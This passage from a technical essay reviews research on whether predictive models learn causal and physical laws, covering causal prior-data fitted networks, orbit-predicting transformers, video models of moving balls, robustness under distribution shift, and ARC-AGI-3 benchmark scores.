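An ordinary predictor trained on the agent's own experience can therefore learn the effects of actions. In the box example, an agent that picks boxes without knowing where the prize is will find it 50% of the time, and a model trained on those attempts will predict 50%. If developers mix these attempts equally with the expert's without labelling them, the model will predict 75%. The history also has to be complete. If the agent saw the weather before it acted but the log omits it, the weather is a hidden confounder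 for any model trained on the log.

There is evidence that this kind of training can produce strategies that carry over to new systems. Lampinen and colleagues cite Dasgupta and colleagues (2019), who found that agents trained by reinforcement learning on many causal problems learned to reason causally without explicit instruction. They also cite a less encouraging comparison by Kosoy and colleagues (2022), in which pure imitation performed poorly and a sequence model did somewhat better, but only when forced to explore. For language models, Lampinen and colleagues suggest that one important benefit of reinforcement learning from human feedback may be that the model trains on its own actions.

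A generic model may still handle new combinations of actions badly. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) trained forward models, which predict the results of actions, on simulated systems where a random intervention set one variable in about half the steps, then tested them with two variables set at once. On systems with ten variables, average squared error over three steps rose from 0.029 to 0.039 for a small transformer and from 0.013 to 0.023 for a simpler network. Madapathi then had the planner write the chosen values directly into the predicted state, so that the networks only had to predict what followed. With this change, the transformer's error rose only from 0.023 to 0.024, and the simpler network's was 0.011 in both tests. The original increase therefore came almost entirely from how the networks represented an unfamiliar action, which a designer can correct if they know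 what each action sets.

Training by acting also provides evidence only about things the agent can affect. A language model rewarded for correct proofs and working programs gets a lot of interventional data about which arguments pass a checker and which edits fix a bug, but none about hospitals. An agent learns little about actions it rarely takes. If its policy chooses an action 1% of the time in some situation, a thousand visits to that situation provide about ten trials of the action, and a policy that almost always chooses something else may provide none. Even interactive tests such as ARC-AGI-3 use environments where trying things out is safe and easy.

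### Training on simulated interventions

Where real experiments are too slow or dangerous, developers can simulate them. A prior-data fitted network (PFN) trains on whole simulated datasets and then makes predictions about a new dataset without further training. It is a transformer, like most language models. *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to interventions. For each training example, a program draws a random structural causal model, generates a table of observations from it, then intervenes on one variable, the treatment, and records the outcome. The network receives the table, the chosen treatment and one individual's characteristics, and training raises the probability it gives to the recorded outcome. The network has only 7.3 million parameters, and training it on millions of simulated systems took 48 hours on one graphics card.

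Such a network learns to average over the simulated systems that could have produced the table, weighting each by how common it was in training. These frequencies are its prior. Models A, B and C fit the shop records equally well. If the designer's program generates the three equally often, the ideal answer for P(high sales | do(advertise)) is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.63. If it generates A 80% of the time, the ideal answer is 0.82. More records would not change either answer. The method replaces a single assumed causal graph with a distribution over graphs, so the quality of its answers depends on that distribution.

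Researchers have chosen quite different priors:

| Model | What the simulated systems assume |
|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Many kinds of causal structure, including hidden confounders that leave the effect undetermined |
| Use What You Know | Similar to Do-PFN, but users can supply whatever they know of the graph |
| CausalPFN | All confounders are on record, and every individual could have received either treatment |
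| CausalFM | A separate model for each of several sets of assumptions that make the effect identifiable |

Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) prove in *CausalPFN* that, as records accumulate, the ideal estimates under a prior converge on the true average outcomes if and only if the observational distribution determines those averages in every case the prior includes. A designer who wants this guarantee has to leave cases like the shops out of the prior. Robertson and colleagues keep such cases and want the network's predictions to reflect the uncertainty. In their simulations with a hidden confounder, Do-PFN gave suitably wide ranges of outcomes.

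The Do-PFN experiments also isolate the effect of the training target. Robertson and colleagues trained a second network, Dont-PFN, on the same kinds of simulated system to predict ordinary observed outcomes. Across six types of causal problem, Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better than Dont-PFN and about as well as methods that received the true causal graph. So in this setting, a generic transformer learned to answer causal questions when its training data contained the answers.

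### How these models perform on real data

Testing on real data is harder because the true effects are rarely known. Robertson and colleagues used real datasets on smartphone sales and law students, but simulated the "true" outcomes of interventions from widely accepted causal graphs. CausalPFN had the best average rank on 310 tasks from three standard benchmarks. One of them, IHDP, uses data on 747 children from a real trial of early support for premature infants. However, as *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) explains, its outcomes are simulated from the recorded characteristics alone, which rules out hidden confounding. The benchmark therefore satisfies CausalPFN's main assumption by design. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), which introduced CausalFM, also reports better results than current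 estimators on a variety of benchmarks.

An independent comparison was less favourable. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, simulated 40 systems and gave the models different variables from each. In one version, the data included the confounder. In the other three, the data included a step between treatment and outcome, a random influence on the treatment, or noisy measurements of the confounder. Each version contained enough information to identify the same effect. None of the three causal PFNs (Do-PFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM) was consistently the best. TabPFN, an ordinary predictor for tables, had the lowest error in three of the four versions when combined with the appropriate causal formula, and CausalFM had the lowest in the other. Do-PFN and CausalPFN received the extra variables but no information about their roles, which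 may explain part of the gap.

Jung and colleagues also altered the systems to test whether the estimates responded correctly. Reversing the confounder's influence on the outcome left the treatment effect unchanged, but CausalPFN's estimates changed considerably. When they doubled the treatment effect, Do-PFN's estimates tracked the change poorly. Both errors matter under distribution shift, where a model's answer should change if and only if the correct answer does.

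Twins are the closest thing to a real counterfactual. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (Danisman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the heavier and lighter twin at birth as the same individual under two conditions. Most earlier causal PFNs learn the two outcomes separately, and so treat them as independent. If each outcome has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.6, the individual effect has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8, while assuming independence gives 2. No experiment can measure this correlation directly, but a simulator can produce both outcomes for every individual. Training on both reduced the squared error in predicting one twin's outcome from the other's by 22–48% compared with older versions that had to guess the correlation, though these did about as well when the guess was close to the right value.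 Danisman and colleagues conclude that causal PFNs "do not solve causal inference" at this stage.

Real randomised trials can at least show when a model reports an effect that doesn't exist. Jung and colleagues took three trials, one of HIV drugs and two of bonuses for unemployed people who found work, and had the models estimate the treatment's effect on something measured before the treatment began, so the true effect was zero. CausalFM had the smallest error of the three causal PFNs in every trial, and in one trial Do-PFN's mean squared error was almost 80 times as large. But a model that always output zero would get a perfect score on this test. On two benchmarks based on a job-training programme, where the effects are not zero, CausalFM had the largest error of the three.

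## Whether accurate predictors learn the law behind the data

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, and astronomers could use his rules to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later derived the same ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Kepler's rules and Newton's law give practically the same predictions for an undisturbed planet, but only Newton's law also applies to a cannonball or a spacecraft that fires its engine mid-orbit. A network that predicts orbits accurately might therefore have learned Kepler's rules, Newton's law, or neither.

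### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems with one to ten planets each and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

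They then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a small new dataset, to output the gravitational force on each planet. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to output the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems, then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its outputs. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the outputs of a very simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

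The simple predictor had an unfair advantage because it used the planet's mass, which the network could barely infer from the positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose joint motion should reveal both masses. Its predictions implied F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong.

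They also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model the positions in five solar systems and ten force values per system, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so the difficulty was in recognising that it applied. The test was small, and stronger models have since replaced all three.

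### How the inductive bias probe works

Force is only one quantity that depends on the masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues wanted a general test of whether a network tends to base its solutions to new tasks on the system's true state. In the simplest example of their test, the inductive bias probe, a walker moves along a line of up to five positions. The network receives only the moves (left, right or stay) and learns to predict the next one. The state is the walker's current position.

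1. The researchers invent a new task by giving each position a random label, 0 or 1. They label 100 move sequences accordingly.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the network on those 100 examples.
3. They record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. They repeat this with 100 different tasks, each time starting again from the original network.
5. They compare the predictions for pairs of sequences. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so a network that relies on position should label them alike in every task. Sequences that end at different positions should often get different labels.

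Step 3 has no single correct answer because 100 examples may not determine the label of every state. For systems with continuous states, such as orbits, the probe therefore compares the network with an oracle, a predictor that receives the state directly and learns from the same examples. If the oracle makes similar predictions for two orbits, the network should too. The orbit transformer did badly on this test, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

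For the walker and the board game Othello, the probe gives two scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In Othello the state is the board, and the network sees only the list of moves. The table shows results for a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory.

| Network | Walker: same state treated alike | Walker: different states told apart | Othello: same state treated alike | Othello: different states told apart |
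|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pre-training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pre-trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, no pre-training | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pre-trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Pre-training helped the LSTM considerably on the walker. On Othello, it did not improve the transformer's first score and lowered the second, even though the pre-trained transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time.

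Vafa and colleagues' explanation is that training a network only to predict the next move does little to make it distinguish different boards that allow exactly the same next moves. The pre-trained transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the boards shared their legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned another kind of network to output the whole board, and it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

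Another of their results is more favourable to prediction. When they fine-tuned the Othello networks to judge which player had more tiles, the pre-trained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% without pre-training. So learning to predict moves had taught it much about the board, even though it did not reliably use the board state when given only 100 examples of an arbitrary new task.

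### Whether scale or set-up was at fault

Vafa and colleagues had used 20 billion tokens, so a shortage of data was not the obvious cause of the failure. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributed it to three features of the set-up.

The first was the conversion of positions into tokens. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of distant ones, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,001 is next to bin 3,002. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear readout of the trained network's token representations explained only 86% of the variance in the true coordinates. A circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds of points. A network that represents positions this poorly can't calculate distances well, which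 it would need to do to calculate gravity.

More data improves the map, but finer bins make it harder to learn. In experiments with a simple one-dimensional wave, the unexplained share of the variance followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52·D^(−1.15)·V^(1.33),

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Sixteen times as many bins therefore require about 25 times as much data for an equally good map. Making the token representations larger stopped helping at about eight dimensions. With 7,000 bins, the improvement from extra data also slowed markedly as the dataset approached 100 million tokens.

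Using the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem but creates another. When the network feeds its own predictions back in as input, small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, the numerical version predicted more accurately than the token version at every dataset size they tried.

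Even then the network did not learn Newton's account. It learned Kepler's, and the reason was the third feature, the length of its context. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) − GMΔt²·r(t)/|r(t)|³,

where r is now the planet's position relative to the star, M is the star's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the star's pull. In Liu and colleagues' simulation GM is 1 and Δt is 0.2, so the pull shifts the next position by 0.04 at a distance of 1 and by 0.01 at a distance of 2. A network that sees only the last two positions has to work out this term. A network that sees a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

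Liu and colleagues tested for both solutions with linear probes, which are linear formulas fitted to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal states. The table gives the share of variance the probes explained.

| Quantity | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

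So the set-up was at least partly at fault. An ordinary transformer learned to represent the force almost perfectly, with no increase in scale, once the researchers changed its inputs and shortened its context. But the result counts against the view that scaled prediction suffices, because the networks with long contexts predicted orbits more accurately. They averaged over many positions, which made them less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing by loss would therefore have kept the long-context, Keplerian network. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two.

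Their simulation is also easier than the original because every star in it has the same mass, whereas the stars in Vafa and colleagues' data range from half to five times the sun's mass. A network with a context of two would not have enough information on that data, because two positions are enough to calculate how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly its star pulls. Liu and colleagues also did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks, so it's unclear whether the Newtonian one would pass.

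### Whether the test erased the physics

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, make the different objection that fine-tuning changes a network's parameters and so may destroy the knowledge that researchers are trying to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but froze its parameters and fitted a linear probe to predict the force. On 50 test sets outside the training distribution, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the frozen network's result depended largely on what the network had computed from those positions.

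They also traced the failure to fine-tuning, which had weakened the network's internal signals for speed and distance but left the signal for mass intact. The fine-tuning data came only from our solar system, where the star's mass is always 1, and such narrow data did little to preserve the network's more general knowledge.

A correlation of 0.91 accounts for about 83% of the variance, and the probe's estimates were off by about a quarter on average. Liu and colleagues found roughly the same in their network with a long context. Both results suggest that a transformer trained on long stretches of orbit represents the force fairly well, but less exactly than the law would require.

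Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova poorly. Linear probes on the frozen states found almost no trace of the internal energy, with correlations of about 0.2 at most. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, evidently by teaching the network something it had not learned before.

This objection weakens the force experiment more than the Othello results. When Vafa and colleagues increased fine-tuning on Othello from 10 steps to 500, one of the transformer's scores fell only from 0.78 to 0.71 and the other rose only from 0.59 to 0.63. If fine-tuning gradually erased what the network had learned about the board, the scores should have changed more, though it could have done so very quickly. Erasure would also matter in practice, because if a small, narrow dataset is enough to erase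 the physics a network has learned, a user who adapts the network to a new setting will get the damaged version.

### Videos of moving balls

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, came closer to a pure test of scale because they kept the training method the same and varied only the size of the model and the dataset. They trained diffusion models, which generate video by removing noise step by step, on short simulated videos of coloured balls that move at constant speed, collide, or fall in an arc. Each model received the first three frames and generated the rest. Software measured the balls' velocities from the pixels of the generated video.

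When a video model was scaled up from 22 million parameters and 30,000 training videos to 310 million parameters and 3 million videos, its velocity error for a ball moving at constant speed fell from 0.022 to 0.012. The measuring software itself has an error of 0.010, so there was little room for further improvement. But when the ball's speed and size were outside the training range, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. Scale had no consistent effect on the error outside that range. A model with 90 million parameters had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters did no better.

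The mistakes had a pattern. Kang and colleagues trained a model on videos of balls moving from left to right at speeds between 2.5 and 4, then showed it slower ones. In the videos it generated, the slow balls sped up towards the training speeds. When the training set also contained mirror images of the videos, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction. This reversal is physically wrong, but it would make sense if the model were imitating the training video that seems most similar.

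Colour mattered most in deciding which video was most similar, followed by size, speed and shape. In all 1,400 tests, a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares. Every training video fitted both "objects keep their shape" and "red objects are round", so this is another case of underdetermination, though nearly any person would choose the first rule.

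Interpolation worked better. Models trained only on very slow and very fast balls pushed intermediate speeds towards one extreme or the other, but these errors largely disappeared as Kang and colleagues narrowed the gap in training speeds. For collisions, the models did well on unseen pairs of speeds surrounded by training examples and badly on pairs outside that region.

### More videos or more combinations

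Scaling worked best on new combinations of familiar objects. In a second simulator, Kang and colleagues placed a red ball with four of eight kinds of object, such as bars, jars and sticks, and let everything fall and collide. They kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

| Parameters | Combinations in training | Videos in training | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
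|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

Kang and colleagues attribute the fall from 67% to 10% to the greater variety of combinations, but each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the number of videos also grew. Two details support their explanation. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the first model had as much training as the others but saw each video more often (about 430 times, against about 43 for the third). It also made few errors on the combinations in its training data, so its 600,000 videos were enough to learn those well. A test could separate the two effects by holding the number of videos constant, for example by spreading 600,000 of them over all 60 combinations. The effect of model size is clearer,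 since the last two rows differ only in that.

### How far the result extends

These results come from flat, brightly coloured shapes and fairly small models. The experiments on speed covered at most a 20-fold range of parameters, which could easily hide a slow improvement. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found for text, 20 times the parameters would cut the loss by about 20%, and the error on speeds outside the training range varied by more than that between datasets. The training videos also covered only one narrow range of speeds, while videos on the internet cover a much wider one.

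*Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulator with five kinds of motion, but its baseline was the smallest of Kang and colleagues' models. The baseline's average position error rose from 0.069 inside the training range to 0.369 outside it. Training a single model on all five kinds of motion did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. The error fell from 0.705 to 0.615 for constant speed but rose from 0.459 to 0.978 for falling balls.

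Li and colleagues also built a model that computes motion by fixed arithmetic. Acceleration updates velocity, velocity updates position, and the network supplies only the change in acceleration. Its average error was 0.044 inside the range and 0.057 outside, so the opening frames contain enough information to predict the unfamiliar motions. But they wrote the crucial part of the law into the model, so its success isn't evidence that training could find it.

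Outsiders seldom know what large video models were trained on, so they cannot say exactly which events fall outside the training data. Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, instead tested models on events that depart from routine. They collected 1,487 clips of real mishaps, such as a child stumbling on a pavement, and cut each one at the moment when the mishap became unavoidable. When current video models received only the opening, they tended to continue it with something routine. Their continuations came closer to the real event when the prompt described what was about to happen. A separate AI system had inferred that description from the opening alone, which shows that the openings contained signs of the coming mishap.

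This resembles the copying of familiar cases in Kang and colleagues' experiments, but it could have other causes. A model may accurately represent how a stumbling child falls but fail to detect the stumble, or it may be biased towards the most common continuation.

### What internal states contain

A network can also carry correct information that its output doesn't reflect. In the classic example, from 2023, researchers trained probes that could recover the Othello board from inside networks that had seen only lists of moves. Many took this as a sign that prediction produces world models. Vafa and colleagues point out that the probes gave different results depending on whether the researchers described each tile by its colour or by whether it belonged to the player about to move. They also point to later work which found that such a network computes its moves with many narrow rules of thumb.

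Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, tested whether three video generators with between one and two billion parameters represent physics internally. These models normally turn noise into video. The researchers ran them in reverse, turning existing clips into noise, and recorded the internal states along the way. They then trained linear probes on these states to separate physically possible events from impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen.

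Averaged over two benchmarks, the probes were right 81% of the time for the best generator and 71% for one version of V-JEPA 2, a video model based on LeCun's JEPA. Probes on the compressed video that enters the generator did no better than chance, so the distinction must arise inside the generator. For videos from Kang and colleagues' simulator, the internal states also predicted a falling ball's starting position almost perfectly and explained between 88% and nearly 100% of the variance in its starting speed.

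Esmati and colleagues conclude that video models encode more about which events are possible than their generated videos show. The evidence that models encode this information is good, at least on simple scenes. On a harder benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras, probing accuracy fell to between 55% and 68% for every model tested. The evidence for a gap between what models encode and what they generate is less direct, because the main probing results come from benchmark clips rather than from faulty videos the models generated. Establishing that gap would require showing that when a model generates an impossible event, its internal states mark the event as impossible at that moment.

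A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. When Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time, the layers that most affected the plausibility of the resulting video were generally not the ones where plausibility was easiest to read. A probe can also recover a quantity from a space that mixes it with others, as with the positions of the cup and the knife.

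### A test that could settle it

Failure outside the training range does not clearly show that a model missed the law behind its data. Data on slow balls do not determine how fast ones behave, and Newton's laws break down near the speed of light. A fairer test would keep every speed and distance within the training range and use cases where the competing rules predict different outcomes.

Pushing a planet off its orbit could show whether a network trained only on undisturbed orbits has learned Newton's law. Suppose the planet is circling its star at a distance of 1 and a push raises its speed by 10%. By Newton's law, it moves onto an ellipse that takes it out to a distance of about 1.53, which it reaches about 22 of Liu and colleagues' time steps later. The network has seen many orbits of this kind in training. A network that computes the pull from the latest positions should follow the new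 orbit as soon as the push is over, but one that fits a single ellipse to its whole context will go wrong because most of the positions in that context are from the old circle. Liu and colleagues only speculate that their Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

The decisive experiment would be to run this test on a series of networks with long contexts, each much larger than the last and trained on more undisturbed orbits. If the error after the push fell steadily towards zero, the networks would have learned the law through prediction at scale alone. If the error stayed level across a thousandfold increase in compute, but adding a modest number of pushed orbits to the training data removed it, the networks would have been missing records of interventions. If the error persisted even with those records, and a network with built-in mechanics succeeded, the result would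 favour explicit structure. To confirm that a successful network uses the force, researchers could halve its internal value for the distance, which should make the predicted pull four times as strong.

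## Whether larger models hold up when the distribution changes

Researchers can push a simulated planet off its orbit because they wrote the simulator. Nobody knows all the laws that produced a billion photographs or web pages, so researchers usually test models trained on such data by comparing their scores on data like the training data with their scores on data that differs in a known way.

A larger model can score better on unfamiliar data for three reasons. It may generalise better, coping with inputs unlike anything in its training set. Its larger training set may contain material similar to the test, so that the test is no longer unfamiliar. Or the model may adapt during use, learning from its current input or from the results of its own actions. These explanations have different implications for how the model will handle a change that no training set covers, or one it must respond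 to before it can gather information.

### Height above the line

Better accuracy under shift may only mean that a model is better at everything. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 image classifiers. They plotted each model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, against its accuracy on a shifted test set, such as new photographs of the same categories. With accuracies converted to log-odds, the ordinary models lie close to a straight line. If β(x) is the accuracy under shift that this line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy x, then

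effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(accuracy on familiar data).

Suppose the line for some shift predicts that the odds of a correct answer halve. A model that is right on 80% of familiar images has odds of 4 to 1, which would fall to 2 to 1, so its predicted accuracy on the shifted images is 66.7%. If it actually scores 75%, its effective robustness is 8.3 percentage points. A second model that scores 90% on familiar images and 81.8% on shifted ones is more accurate on both, but its effective robustness is zero because 81.8% is what the line predicts.

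A training method can also raise effective robustness by making a model worse at the original task. If a method lowers the ordinary model's accuracy from 80% to 70% on the original test set and from 66.7% to 60% on the shifted one, the model ends up 6.2 points above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that a method causes, which is −6.7 points in this example. Few of their models had positive values on both measures, and none had large values on both.

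Scaling could be enough even without effective robustness. In this example, a model that reached 99% on familiar images would reach 98% on the shifted ones if the line continued that far. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues found similar lines for satellite images, wildlife photographs and other data, and the lines held across architectures and training set sizes. The relation was weaker for some kinds of artificial image corruption and for tissue slides from a new hospital. The slope also depends on the shift. Kang and colleagues' video models improved with scale at familiar speeds but not at unfamiliar ones, which is equivalent to a nearly flat line.

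### What made CLIP robust

The largest jump above the line came in 2021 with OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained to match 400 million web images with their captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short caption for each category, so it needs no training on ImageNet. OpenAI compared the best version of CLIP with a ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, because the two had the same ImageNet accuracy.

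| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New photographs of the same categories | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects in unusual positions | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |

If the ResNet lies on the line, CLIP's effective robustness on renditions is about 51 points. But "familiar data" here means ImageNet, which only the ResNet was trained on. CLIP learned from the web, where cartoons and sketches are common.

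CLIP also differed from earlier classifiers in the amount and source of its data, its use of captions, and its training objective. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, varied these separately. They collected the original captions for many ImageNet photographs and trained CLIP-style models on the pairs. These models lacked CLIP's robustness, which suggests that language was not responsible for it. Switching to YFCC, a broader collection of pictures from the photo site Flickr, changed robustness substantially. Fang and colleagues conclude that the choice of training distribution matters most, and that set size, captions and objective matter little or not at all. More images from the same source can still make a model more accurate, but its accuracy under shift improves only as much as its accuracy on the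 standard test set would predict.

CLIP classifies each picture separately, so adaptation during use can't explain its scores. That leaves two explanations for the finding about data. CLIP may have learned more general features from varied images, or its web training data may have contained the test images or near-copies of them. In 2023 a group that included Prasanna Mayilvahanan and Thaddäus Wiedemer removed the images most similar to the test sets from a web dataset, until the closest remaining matches were no more similar to the test images than the closest matches in ImageNet. CLIP models trained on the remaining images did worse on some of the tests, but their overall performance stayed high, so near-copies were not the main explanation.

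The following year, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and others filtered the training data more strictly. They sorted web images by style and trained CLIP models only on natural photographs, excluding drawings, paintings and other renditions. Much of the performance on renditions disappeared. I think the two results are compatible, because a model can recognise a drawing of a violin without having seen that particular drawing, but it helps a great deal to have seen other drawings. If so, most of what looked like generalisation to a new style was generalisation within a familiar one, which is useful but much closer to what ordinary classifiers already did.

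### How loss on one kind of text carries over to another

Language models have their own version of the line, with losses in place of accuracies. Researchers fit a curve of the form

L₂ = K·(L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂,

where L₁ and L₂ are a model's losses on two datasets, E₁ and E₂ are the floors they approach, and K and κ set the shape. The constant offset that Kaplan and colleagues found for books and Wikipedia is the case where K and κ are both 1.

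Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared language models that differed in pre-training data, size, tokenizer, training settings and architecture. The pre-training data determined which curve related a model's loss on one dataset to its loss on another. Model size and the other factors generally had little effect on the curve, even the difference in architecture between transformers such as Llama and state-space models such as Mamba, which process text quite differently. Larger models are further along a curve, so they still have lower losses on both datasets.

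In an invented example, K and κ are 1, E₁ is 1.7, and L₂ is the loss on scientific papers. Corpus A is mostly news and has a floor E₂ of 2.4, so no amount of scaling on it can bring L₂ below 2.4. Corpus B includes some science and has a floor of 2.0. Two models with the same L₁ of 2.2, one trained on each corpus, would have losses of 2.9 and 2.5 on the papers. To reach 2.5 with corpus A, a developer would have to lower L₁ to 1.8, which cuts its excess over E₁ from 0.5 to 0.1. If that excess shrinks with an exponent of 0.3 in both parameters and data, this fivefold cut takes about 210 times as much of each.

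This result is evidence against relying on scale alone when the kind of data is fixed, but it is encouraging for anyone who can choose the data. It doesn't support the view that models need a different structure, since changing the architecture hardly moved the curve. However, none of the architectures named in the study has explicit variables for hidden causes. The study measures average losses on existing collections of text and tasks, so it provides little evidence about rare concepts or interventions.

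### Games without instructions

A more demanding test should contain things that no model has seen and require the model to find out how they work. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, launched a benchmark designed for this. In the games that the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games rely on basic notions such as objects, symmetry, gravity and creatures with goals, and avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones.

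There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The designers made the private games harder and gave them mostly different mechanics, so that practice on the public games would help less.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. Each level scores (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model takes, with a small bonus for beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that finishes only the first, in the baseline number of actions, gets 1/15 of the points, or 6.7%.

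Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished it. Each game is therefore solvable by some people, but not necessarily by everyone. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models. Scores then rose quickly, to 30.2% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and, in September, to 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on an adapted one (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). For the latest models, the adapted scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* and the standard scores from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz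 (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a slightly lower standard score of 79% in November.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79–81% | 97.7% |
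| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

On the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who completed the level.

This change is real and very large, though its cause is less clear. Arguments that models of this kind cannot work out unfamiliar rules no longer hold.

### What the model remembers

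The difference between the last two columns comes from the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The standard set-up keeps only the notes the model writes in its replies. The adapted set-up also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The model's parameters are the same in both, so the 37-point difference for GPT-6 Astra is not due to scale.

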